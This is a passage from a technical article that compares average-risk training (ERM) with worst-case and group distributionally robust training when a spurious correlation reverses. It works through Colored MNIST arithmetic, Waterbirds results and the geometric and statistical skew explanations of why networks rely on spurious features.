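# Average-risk training and worst-case training when a spurious correlation reverses

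## Average risk, worst-case risk and correlations that change

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow". Engineers usually build one by running an algorithm that adjusts the function until its average error on a set of labelled examples is small. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-risk training, and most machine learning uses it. It works well when later inputs resemble the training examples, but it can fail badly when the training data contain a spurious feature, which is one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label can change afterwards. Worst-case training instead looks for the classifier whose highest error over a chosen range of conditions is as low as possible.

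### Cows on grass, cows on sand

The usual illustration is a thought experiment described in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most of the training pictures of cows show green pasture, and most of the pictures of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach, which any person would easily recognise. This can happen even when the optimisation works correctly. The pictures also show the animal's shape, an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in every condition considered, but minimising average error does not in itself favour shape over grass.

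Real systems have made this mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were no person, water, beach, outdoors and seashore. The paper also reports a test with camera traps, fixed cameras that passing animals set off, which is more useful evidence than a few photographs. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at nine others in the same region. Its error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at the new locations. Those locations differed in lighting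 and camera as well as scenery, and the test does not separate these causes.

Those systems date from 2018, but later, much larger models still fail in related ways. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on synthetic pictures with and without a suspected spurious feature. It keeps a case only if the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max differs by at least 30% between the two sets. Because the benchmark selects for failures, it shows that they exist but not how common they are. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies the problem in actions rather than labels. Its agent learned from rewards (reinforcement learning) to search the web for factual questions and to run Python code for mathematical ones. In training, a particular pair of formatting tags accompanied the factual questions. When the same tags followed a mathematics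 question, the agent searched the web.

### What average-risk training guarantees

A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it is; the simplest one is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model with parameters $\theta$ is its expected loss over the distribution $P$ that produces inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

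Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute this. ERM replaces it with the average over the $n$ training examples, and picks the model for which that average is lowest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

The justification comes from statistical learning theory. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, assumes that inputs come independently from a distribution that is unknown but fixed, and that labels follow from inputs by a rule of chance that is also unknown but fixed. Under that assumption, minimising the average training loss leads to the lowest attainable risk as the data grow if and only if training loss converges to true risk uniformly, over all the models in the class at once. For two-label problems he also gives a bound. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every model in the class satisfies

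$$\text{true error} < \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1)-\ln\eta}{n}},$$

where $h$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. For linear rules on ten features, $h$ is 11. With 10,000 examples and $\eta=0.05$ the margin is about 0.10, and with a million examples it is about 0.012. (For a large neural network $h$ can be so big that the bound is empty, although such networks often do well on average anyway.)

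The bound holds for any $P$, provided the same $P$ generates both the training data and the later data. If a rule classifies pictures by their landscape and is right on 90% of a large training set, the bound implies that it will be right on about 90% of new pictures from the same source. It gives no guarantee for pictures from a different source, however much data from the old source is added.

Practitioners often shuffle all their data before they split off a test set, so the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution holds by construction. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike, which discarded information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. Arjovsky and colleagues call shuffling "something that we do, not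 something that Nature does for us". A good score on a shuffled test set is therefore no evidence that a model will perform well when a correlation changes.

### Environments, groups and agreement rates

An environment is a condition under which someone collects data, such as a country, a hospital or a camera location, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. A model has a separate risk, $R^e$, in each environment $e$. In the thought experiment, one environment might be a country where 80% of cow pictures show pasture, and another a country where 90% do. Since the link between cows and pasture differs between these two countries, it may well be very different in a third.

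Within an environment, a group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so two animals and two landscapes make four groups. The landscape points to the right label for cows on grass and camels on sand, which are called aligned examples, and to the wrong label for cows on sand and camels on grass, which are called conflicting examples. The agreement rate $q$ is the share of aligned examples in an environment. A rule that uses only the landscape therefore has accuracy $q$. With equal numbers of cows and camels, $q = 0.5$ means that landscape and animal are uncorrelated.

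A model trained at one agreement rate may face several others:

| Change in the correlation | $q$ in training | $q$ at test time | Animal that grass indicates at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens | 0.9 | 0.7 | Cow, less reliably |
| Vanishes | 0.9 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Reverses | 0.9 | 0.1 | Camel |

A reversal is a move from above 0.5 to below it. Unlike the milder changes, it makes a model that relies on the landscape do worse than chance. Arjovsky and colleagues built a reversal into Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits in which colour is the spurious feature.

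Covariate shift is another matter. There the distribution of the inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays as it was: more pictures come from dusk, say, but a given picture is as likely to show a cow as before. A small calculation brings out the difference. Suppose that a program reads the animal's shape correctly 80% of the time in every environment, with errors unrelated to the landscape. The shape reads "cow" and the background is sand. At an agreement rate of 0.9 the probability of a cow is

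$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}\approx 0.31,$$

so "camel" is the better answer. At an agreement rate of 0.1 the same formula gives 0.97. The input has not changed and the best answer has. Under covariate shift this cannot happen.

The distinction is less clear when the image leaves no doubt about the label. A sharp photograph of a cow shows a cow on any background, so the probability of the label given the whole image stays the same when the background agrees with the label more or less often. Formally, this change in the agreement rate is a covariate shift. However, it does change the probability of the label given the background alone, which is the probability that matters for a model that has learned to rely on the background.

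### The two objectives side by side

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the average-risk and worst-case objectives in the same notation. With $\hat P$ for the training examples, they are

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))].$$

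The second is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Its uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the collection of test distributions over which it takes the maximum, and the symbol sup stands for the highest value, or the limit of the highest values. Everything depends on what goes into $\mathcal{Q}$; a set that admits every distribution close to the training one can already be too pessimistic to be useful. Sagawa and colleagues admit all mixtures of known groups, in any proportions. An average can never exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture is always one that consists of a single group, and the objective reduces to

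$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$. This is group DRO. It requires group labels for the training examples, though not at test time.

The two objectives can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Take two imaginary models and training data with an agreement rate of 0.9:

| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
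|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 45% | 99% | 92% |
| Cows on sand | 5% | 40% | 88% |
| Camels on sand | 45% | 98% | 91% |
| Camels on grass | 5% | 50% | 87% |
| Average | | 93.2% | 91.1% |
| Worst group | | 40% | 87% |

Model A's average accuracy is two points higher than model B's, so anyone who chooses by average accuracy will choose model A. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is less than half that of model B. Pooling the aligned groups and pooling the conflicting groups makes it possible to calculate average accuracy in other environments. Model A scores 98.5% on aligned examples and 45% on conflicting ones, against 91.5% and 87.5% for model B. At any agreement rate $q$, with the classes still balanced, accuracy is $q$ times the aligned figure plus $1-q$ times the conflicting figure. Model A is ahead only while $q$ stays above about 0.86. At 0.5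 it scores 71.8% against 89.5%, and at 0.1 it scores 50.4% against 87.9%. A drop from 0.9 to 0.85 is therefore enough to make model A the wrong choice, even without a complete reversal. If the accuracy within each group stays the same and only the proportions change, a model's average accuracy cannot fall below its worst-group accuracy.

Trained networks show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so getting all 56 wrong would lower training accuracy by just 1.2 percentage points. On test images, their ERM model had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, where the spurious feature was gender and the task was to recognise hair colour, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which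 words such as "never" tend to appear in contradictions, they were 82.5% and 65.7%. These models had fitted nearly all of their training examples, including those in small groups, so the weakness appeared only on new data.

Worst-group accuracy has since become a standard measure for this problem. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the primary metric and also reports average accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* measures how much a model relies on the shortcut by the gap between the worst group's risk and the average risk. With error as the loss, that gap is 53 points for model A above and 4 for model B. Such measures are still needed, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes reliance on spurious features as quite common across machine learning benchmarks.

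### Where the objectives come from

Modern ERM comes from Vapnik's learning theory, much of which took shape in the 1970s and 1980s. His 1989 work with Chervonenkis tied the principle's soundness to uniform convergence. The worst-case rule is older, and Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, made it part of a general theory of decisions under uncertainty. According to a biography at the University of St Andrews, his first paper on the subject introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk, but there is some disagreement about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald himself dated the basic ideas to a 1939 publication and the connection with game theory to 1945, the year of *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945).

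Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) defines a Bayes solution as one that minimises the average risk over the possible distributions, weighted by their prior probabilities, and a minimax solution as one that minimises the highest risk over them. Wald thought the minimax solution reasonable, in general, when the prior probabilities do not exist or are unknown to the statistician. He averages over distributions, whereas ERM averages over examples from one distribution. But when the training data pool several groups, each group's share of the data acts as its weight, and ERM assumes that these weights will persist. Wald also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior, so minimising the worst-case risk is equivalent to minimising the average risk under the most damaging weights.

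Operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, developed worst-case rules separately. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which drops probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome in a set. The idea received little attention until the late 1990s. Kuhn and colleagues note that it can be too conservative in practice because it treats every outcome in the set alike. DRO reduces this conservatism by preparing for the worst distribution instead of the worst outcome. With either method, the user must choose which outcomes or distributions to include. Wald's statistician, too, had to settle the class of possible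 distributions before looking for a solution.

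## Calculating how average-risk training fails under reversal

Colored MNIST has one invariant feature, the digit's shape, and one spurious feature, its colour, and the reliability of both is set by design. A few lines of arithmetic are therefore enough to predict what empirical risk minimisation (ERM) will learn from it and how badly the resulting model will do when the colour correlation reverses. The same arithmetic shows how far the correlation can weaken before a model that ignores colour becomes the better choice.

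### Building Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues start from the grey images of handwritten digits in MNIST and turn them into a problem with two classes:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The outcome is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Draw a colour code by flipping the final label with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
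4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The agreement rate $q$, the share of images whose colour indicates the right label, is therefore 0.8 and 0.9 in the two training environments and 0.1 at test time. According to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels. Because the environments are the same size, the pooled training data have an agreement rate of 0.85.

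With the label flips in step 2, a classifier that uses only shape is right at most 75% of the time, even if it recognises every digit. Colour has no such limit, because step 3 draws it from the final label rather than the preliminary one. Colour therefore carries information about the flips, which shape cannot. Given the label, whether colour misleads is independent of whether shape does, which simplifies the arithmetic.

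Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the pooled data, and repeated this on the same images without colour. Averaged over ten runs, the accuracies were:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, colour images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM, grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

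Removing the colour lowers ERM's training accuracy by 14 points and raises its test accuracy by 56 points. Both rows use the same algorithm, so the digit shapes alone were enough for ERM to reach the higher test accuracy.

### Why the most accurate rule follows colour

Only four kinds of image matter here, according to whether the colour and the shape point to the right label. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the share of each kind:

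| Colour | Shape | Share in training ($q=0.85$) | Share at test time ($q=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When colour and shape suggest the same label, the most accurate rule predicts that label. They disagree with colour correct on 21.25% of all training images, and with shape correct on 11.25%. Colour alone favours its label by $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$ to 1 and shape alone by $0.75/0.25 = 3$ to 1, so when they disagree the odds favour the colour's label by $5.67/3 \approx 1.89$ to 1. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore always follows the colour and ignores the digit. It scores 85% in training and 10% under reversal, while the shape rule scores 75% in both. Worst-case training over the two training environments would not help, because colour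 is the stronger cue in each of them.

The trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% under reversal, above the calculated 85% and 10%. No rule can be expected to classify more than 85% of new images from the training environments correctly, and with 50,000 images, an excess of 2.4 points is far too large to be chance. The network must have fitted some individual training images, including some with flipped labels. Its test score suggests that it did not always follow colour. A model that used shape on about 11% of the images where the two cues disagree, and colour on the rest, would score 17.1% under reversal.

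More generally, if shape is right with probability $s$, the most accurate rule follows colour when the pooled agreement rate is above $s$ and shape when it is below. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works out a case where the rate is below $s$. It reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and sets the reliability of shape to 0.9 and the agreement rates in training to 0.8 and 0.75. ERM then gives the same labels as the shape rule, so its accuracy stays at 90% even when the agreement rate drops to 0.1. But its confidence still depends on colour, so its squared loss rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28 under reversal, while a predictor that uses shape alone has a loss of 0.18 throughout.

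Text classifiers fail in much the same way, though less uniformly. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained a linear classifier on the output of DistilBERT, a small language model whose parameters they left unchanged. In one experiment, they flipped 20% of the labels and then inserted words that agreed with the label 70% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and never at test time. ERM's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7% at telling helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, and from 81.0% to 41.7% at sorting news articles by topic. In another experiment on the news articles, where a biased selection of examples created the correlation, accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 75.6%.

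The difference probably arises because an article's words indicate its topic more reliably than a review's words indicate whether readers found it helpful. In a further test that supports this explanation, Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two professions using short biographies in which gender was the spurious feature, and then inverted the correlation. ERM's average accuracy was 28.3% for the five pairs of professions closest in meaning and 58.4% for the five most distant pairs. Accuracy was 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals and 77.3% for rappers and paralegals. However, two of the distant pairs stayed below 50%, and the researchers note that distance in meaning does not fully explain the reliance on gender.

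This arithmetic treats the two cues alike, so it cannot identify colour as the spurious feature. It would favour colour just as strongly if colour were the cue that stayed reliable. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) illustrates this with four versions of Colored MNIST, in which the invariant feature is either shape or colour and has either the stronger or the weaker correlation with the label. ERM did well where the invariant feature was colour, the simpler of the two. Without environment labels, a person cannot always tell from the training data alone which version they have, so the knowledge that shape will stay reliable and colour may not has to come from another source.

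### The same calculation in log loss

Networks usually minimise a smoother quantity than accuracy, such as log loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives probability $p$ to the right label. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. It is 4.6 when the right label gets a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.69 when it gets 0.5.

The predictor with the lowest log loss on the training data uses both features and states the true probability of each label. When colour and shape agree, the odds multiply to $5.67\times3=17$ to 1, so it gives their label a probability of $17/18\approx0.944$. When they disagree it gives the colour's label $17/26\approx0.654$. The loss on each kind of image follows:

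| Colour | Shape | Probability given to the right label | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.944 | 0.057 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.654 | 0.425 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.346 | 1.061 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.056 | 2.890 |

Shape is right three quarters of the time whatever the colour does. The average loss is therefore $0.75\times0.057+0.25\times0.425\approx0.149$ on aligned examples, where the colour is right, and $0.75\times1.061+0.25\times2.890\approx1.518$ on conflicting examples, where it is wrong. In an environment with agreement rate $q$ the expected loss is

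$$L(q)=0.149\,q+1.518\,(1-q)\approx1.518-1.369\,q.$$

This gives a loss of 0.354 in training and 1.381 under reversal. A predictor that uses shape alone gives the label indicated by the shape a probability of 0.75 and has a loss of $-0.75\ln0.75-0.25\ln0.25\approx0.562$ in every environment. Images on which both cues are wrong are only 22.5% of the test data but account for nearly half of ERM's loss under reversal, because ERM's predictor gives the wrong label a probability of 94% on each of them.

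Kamath and colleagues calculated the same result with squared loss, using the same reliabilities as in Colored MNIST. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, ERM predicts $\pm0.8889$ when shape and colour agree and $\pm0.3077$ when they disagree, always with the sign indicated by colour. Under reversal, it predicts the wrong label 90% of the time and has a squared loss of 0.985, compared with 0.375 for shape alone and 0.5 for a model that always predicts zero.

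### How far the correlation can weaken

It is tempting to conclude that ERM is the best choice only when nothing shifts. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for something close to this. He states as a theorem that ERM will use spurious features, and fail to generalise, unless the training environment contains no spurious correlations. The same expressions give a way of checking how much truth there is in it:

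| $q$ | Accuracy, colour rule | Accuracy, shape rule | Log loss, ERM predictor | Log loss, shape alone | Lowest log loss attainable at this $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 75% | 0.286 | 0.562 | 0.277 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 75% | 0.354 | 0.562 | 0.354 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 0.491 | 0.562 | 0.463 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 75% | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 0.834 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 75% | 1.381 | 0.562 | 0.277 |

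The ERM predictor has optimal log loss only when the agreement rate is 0.85. The two training environments have rates of 0.8 and 0.9, so it is not optimal in either, although its log loss is within 0.01 of the optimum in both. Its accuracy is optimal over a wider range, because the colour rule is the most accurate one available at any agreement rate above 0.75.

Even when it is less than optimal, ERM beats the shape rule on accuracy until the agreement rate falls to 0.75, and on log loss until it falls to about 0.70. On these numbers, someone who expects the rate to drift from 0.85 to 0.8 has no reason to stop using colour, but someone who thinks it might fall to 0.5 has a strong reason to. Below about 0.60, ERM's log loss exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.693$, so a model that gave both labels a probability of one half on every image would have a lower log loss.

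After complete reversal, at $q=0.1$, colour is as informative as it is at $q=0.9$, but with the opposite meaning. A predictor built for $q=0.1$ would reach 0.277. The ERM predictor does so badly because it uses this strong signal in the wrong direction.

Fokoué's standard is stricter than the comparison with shape. He requires the error to stay within a fixed margin of the causal optimum in every environment. If one of those environments has an agreement rate of 0.1, ERM fails on Colored MNIST, as he says. But the theorem is about the worst environment in a collection, so it gives little guidance when the expected shift is milder.

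Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a result that suits that question better. They bound ERM's excess loss, meaning its loss on the shifted distribution minus the lowest loss attainable there:

$$\text{excess loss}\ \le\ L\cdot d_W(P_S,P_T)+C_n .$$

Here $P_S$ is the training distribution, $P_T$ the test distribution, and $L$ a limit on how fast the loss can change as the input changes. The Wasserstein distance $d_W$ is the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must move to produce the other. The remainder $C_n$ covers sampling error and the difference between the best losses attainable before and after the shift. Li and colleagues also give an example in which the loss does grow in proportion to the shift, so no general bound can grow more slowly. Colored MNIST behaves similarly, since each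 0.05 drop in the agreement rate amounts to recolouring 5% of the images and adds about 0.068 to ERM's log loss. The predictor's performance therefore declines steadily and at some point falls below that of the shape rule.

### When the inputs determine the label

All this depends on the label flips. Without them, shape would always predict the label correctly, its odds of being correct would be infinite, and no agreement rate below 1 could make colour the better cue. The reversal would then count as a covariate shift, as it does for sharp photographs of cows.

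Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare the two situations. For a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, they show that

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to bring ERM within $\nu$ of the lowest attainable risk on the training distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $L$ now stands for the largest possible loss. With a million candidates, $L=1$ and $\nu=\delta=0.05$, that is about 56,000 examples. The expression is the same whether or not the relation between inputs and label changes between environments. What differs is the predictor that ERM approaches. Under covariate shift it is the right one for every environment. If a spurious feature is an effect of the label, as colour is in Colored MNIST, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM approaches a predictor that still uses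 that feature, and infinite data would not correct it.

Experiments by Ahuja and colleagues are consistent with this. They used new versions of Colored MNIST in which the colour correlation arises in different ways. ERM did poorly at every sample size when colour depended on the label, on a hidden common cause or on both. When the correlation came from selecting which images to include, in a way that kept the probability of each label given the image the same, ERM did about as well as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a single predictor that is optimal in every training environment.

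Arjovsky and colleagues concede that ERM is especially useful when some model in the class makes no errors. Such a model has zero error in every environment, so it makes sense to look for zero error in training. They add that this would take data from many environments. Coverage matters for two reasons. First, the training data have to contain conflicting examples. If colour always agreed with the label, the colour rule and the shape rule would both score 100% and average loss could not separate them. At an agreement rate of 0.999, the colour rule would misclassify only 50 of the 50,000 training images. Second, the test inputs have to resemble inputs seen in training, since a perfect score on red and green digits doesn't show how a model will perform on blue ones.

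Even these conditions guarantee less for a trained network than they do in theory. In the Waterbirds data, the bird determines the label and the training set includes conflicting examples, yet the ERM network classified only 60.0% of its worst group correctly. Since the objective favours the bird, this failure comes from how networks learn.

### When the training environments already differ

ERM sometimes holds up although the labels are noisy. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, attribute this to large differences between the training environments. If the environments are far enough apart, they argue, ERM comes close to the invariant predictor without any special method. The argument relies on several assumptions:

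- In the linear case, the label depends on its direct causes through a linear rule that is the same in every environment. All those causes are among the inputs, and no hidden variable interferes with the rule.
- In the general case, some function in the model class labels each environment without error. For two classes the paper also allows noisy labels, provided that the probability of a label never comes too close to one half.
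- The average difference between any two functions in the class has an upper limit.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $\alpha$ between any two training environments, and the number of environments is at least $2e^{\alpha}+1$. For $\alpha=1$ that means seven environments, and for $\alpha=3$ it means 42.

According to the general theorem, larger differences reduce the share of environments in which a model fails, under these assumptions. The proof does not establish this, because it uses Fano's lemma, which gives a lower bound on the average error of any estimator, as if it gave an upper bound. The proof of the linear result also relies on an assumption that the paper does not state, namely that the noise in the label is independent of all the inputs. This cannot be true if one input is an effect of the label.

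The paper's own linear example is more informative. A cause $z_1$ with variance $a$ produces the label $y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1$, and the label produces a spurious feature $z_2=y+\varepsilon_2$. The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have variances $b$ and $c$. Least squares, which is ERM with squared loss, then gives

$$\text{weight on } z_1=\gamma\,\frac{c}{b+c},\qquad \text{weight on } z_2=\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

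If $c$ is much larger than $b$, the spurious feature is so noisy that ERM nearly ignores it. When ERM pools several environments of equal size, its solution depends only on the averages of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a single environment with a large $c$ would have the same effect as several with a large average $c$. Zheng and Teng hold $b$ at 1 and compare training on three environments, where $c$ runs from 1 to 3, to training on thirty, where it runs from 1 to 30. The weight on $z_2$ should fall from about 0.33 to 0.06, and in their experiment the fitted model came closer to the true one. The average of $c$ rose from 2 to 15.5, and that alone accounts for the improvement.

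ERM receives no environment labels, so training environments where colour agrees with the label at rates of 0.8 and 0.9 give it the same pooled distribution as rates of 0.7 and 1.0, or 0.85 in both. Spreading the rates further apart doesn't help unless it also lowers their average. If one environment is at 0.9, the other has to fall below 0.6 before the average drops below 0.75 and shape becomes the stronger cue.

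Zheng and Teng's experiments on Colored MNIST fit this reading. Their ERM model scored 28.3% under reversal when colour was flipped at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in training, and 49.5% when the rates were 0.1 and 0.5. (Colour and label are independent at a flip rate of 0.5; the paper mistakenly gives this rate as 1.0.) The second pair of rates lowers the average agreement between colour and label from 0.85 to 0.70, so a model should be able to score 75% by following shape. But the experiment used only a tenth of MNIST, and even the grayscale model reached only about 65%. Colour, at 0.70, was therefore still slightly more reliable than what the network could learn about shape. The experiment also had only two training environments, while the theorem would require at least five. Zheng and Teng say they did not strictly enforce this condition because they were testing the general argument.

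A regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that large differences between training environments may not help ERM. The example has the same structure, with $\gamma=1$ and $c=1$, but $a$ and $b$ are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ERM on the pooled data gives the spurious feature a weight of $15/16$ and the true cause a weight of $1/16$. Zheng and Teng would exclude this case because they keep the noise in the label constant, but their formula leads to a similar result. Since $a$ does not appear in it, even large differences between environments in the variance of the cause alone do not change the weight on the spurious feature.

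## Finding why a network relies on the spurious feature

In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so ERM must fail because of how training chooses among the many models that fit the training data. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied problems so easy that ERM ought to solve them, and found two causes of failure, geometric skew and statistical skew. Later papers add several more.

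### Problems that ERM ought to solve

Nagarajan and colleagues impose five conditions, each of which rules out a simpler reason for failure:

- The invariant feature determines the label in every environment.
- The invariant feature has the same distribution in every environment, so the animals in the test images are no harder to recognise than those in training.
- Among examples with the same label, the two features are independent.
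- In training the spurious feature takes only two values, $+B$ and $-B$.
- The two features occupy separate coordinates of the input, so a model can ignore one without losing part of the other.

One experiment shows why the last condition matters. Researchers added a line to one colour channel of every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and made the line brighter at test time. The line was unrelated to the label, but the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by at least about 27%. The channel also held a faint copy of the photograph, which the network had learned to use. When the researchers blanked out that copy, the brighter line no longer reduced accuracy.

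The simplest problem that meets all five conditions has labels $y=\pm1$, an invariant feature equal to $y$, and a spurious feature equal to $yB$ with probability $q$ and $-yB$ otherwise. This gives four points, two aligned and two conflicting. A linear classifier computes the score $w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}}$ and predicts its sign. An example's margin is its label times its score, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction.

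Many classifiers label all four points correctly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs forever. This classifier has the smallest weight norm (the length of the weight vector) of all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. For the four points, it has $w_{\text{inv}}=1$ and $w_{\text{sp}}=0$ at any agreement rate below 1. ERM therefore eventually ignores the background in this simplified version of the cows and camels example. Real data must differ from it in some way that leads networks to rely on the spurious feature.

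### Geometric skew

Real examples of a class vary in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm that a max-margin classifier needs to fit MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and found that this norm grows with the number of images. They suspect it grows because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples, but they do not prove that it must.

Fitting a small group of conflicting examples therefore adds little to the norm of the weights. Suppose the invariant feature is $4y$ for easy examples and $y$ for hard ones, and $B=2$. The aligned examples include both kinds, but the few conflicting ones all happen to be easy. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature needs a weight of 1 to give the hard examples a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier has weights of 0.4 on the invariant feature and 0.3 on the spurious one, which also give every training example a margin of at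 least 1, but with a norm of only 0.5. On a hard example with a conflicting background, its margin is $0.4\times1-0.3\times2=-0.2$, so it predicts the wrong label.

The general result compares two norms. Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the norm needed to fit the conflicting examples with the invariant feature alone, and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ the norm needed to fit all examples that way. Geometric skew is the gap between them. With $r=\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and $B=1$, the max-margin classifier satisfies

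$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1,$$

apart from small correction terms in the full statement. If $r=0.04$, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. If $r=0.95$, the weight is at most about 0.05. For values of $r$ between about 0.25 and 0.5 the bounds are too loose to be of much use.

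Three experiments show the effect:

- On MNIST, Nagarajan and colleagues separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 without flipping any labels. They gave a linear classifier 50,000 random features of each image, plus a spurious feature about a tenth as large as the rest of the input. As the agreement rate in training rose from 0.5 to 1, accuracy on test data with an agreement rate of 0 fell steadily.
- On CIFAR-10, they drew coloured lines whose pattern matched the class on half of the training images and took one of the other nine patterns on the rest. A ResNet lost about 10% or more of its accuracy once the correlation was gone.
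- On records of eating habits and physical condition, they trained a linear classifier to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. With the original data it made no test errors. They then selected a training set in which using public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. Accuracy was 99.5% on aligned test records and 57.2% on conflicting ones.

A further experiment shows that the correlation need not be visible. The researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs at random, making all but about 20 of the 18,000 training images bluish, and then tested a ResNet on greenish ones. Colour was unrelated to the label, but accuracy fell by about 20% or more. Their explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels is itself a copy of the photograph. Changing the tint reverses the sign of this copy, which also reverses any prediction the network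 bases on it. Accuracy fell less when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

### Statistical skew

The four points have no geometric skew, because aligned and conflicting examples are equally hard. A classifier trained on them can still rely on the spurious feature, because gradient descent runs for only a finite time.

Take one step of size $\eta$ from zero weights, with the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$. All examples have the same loss at the start, so the step moves the weights along the average of $y$ times the input:

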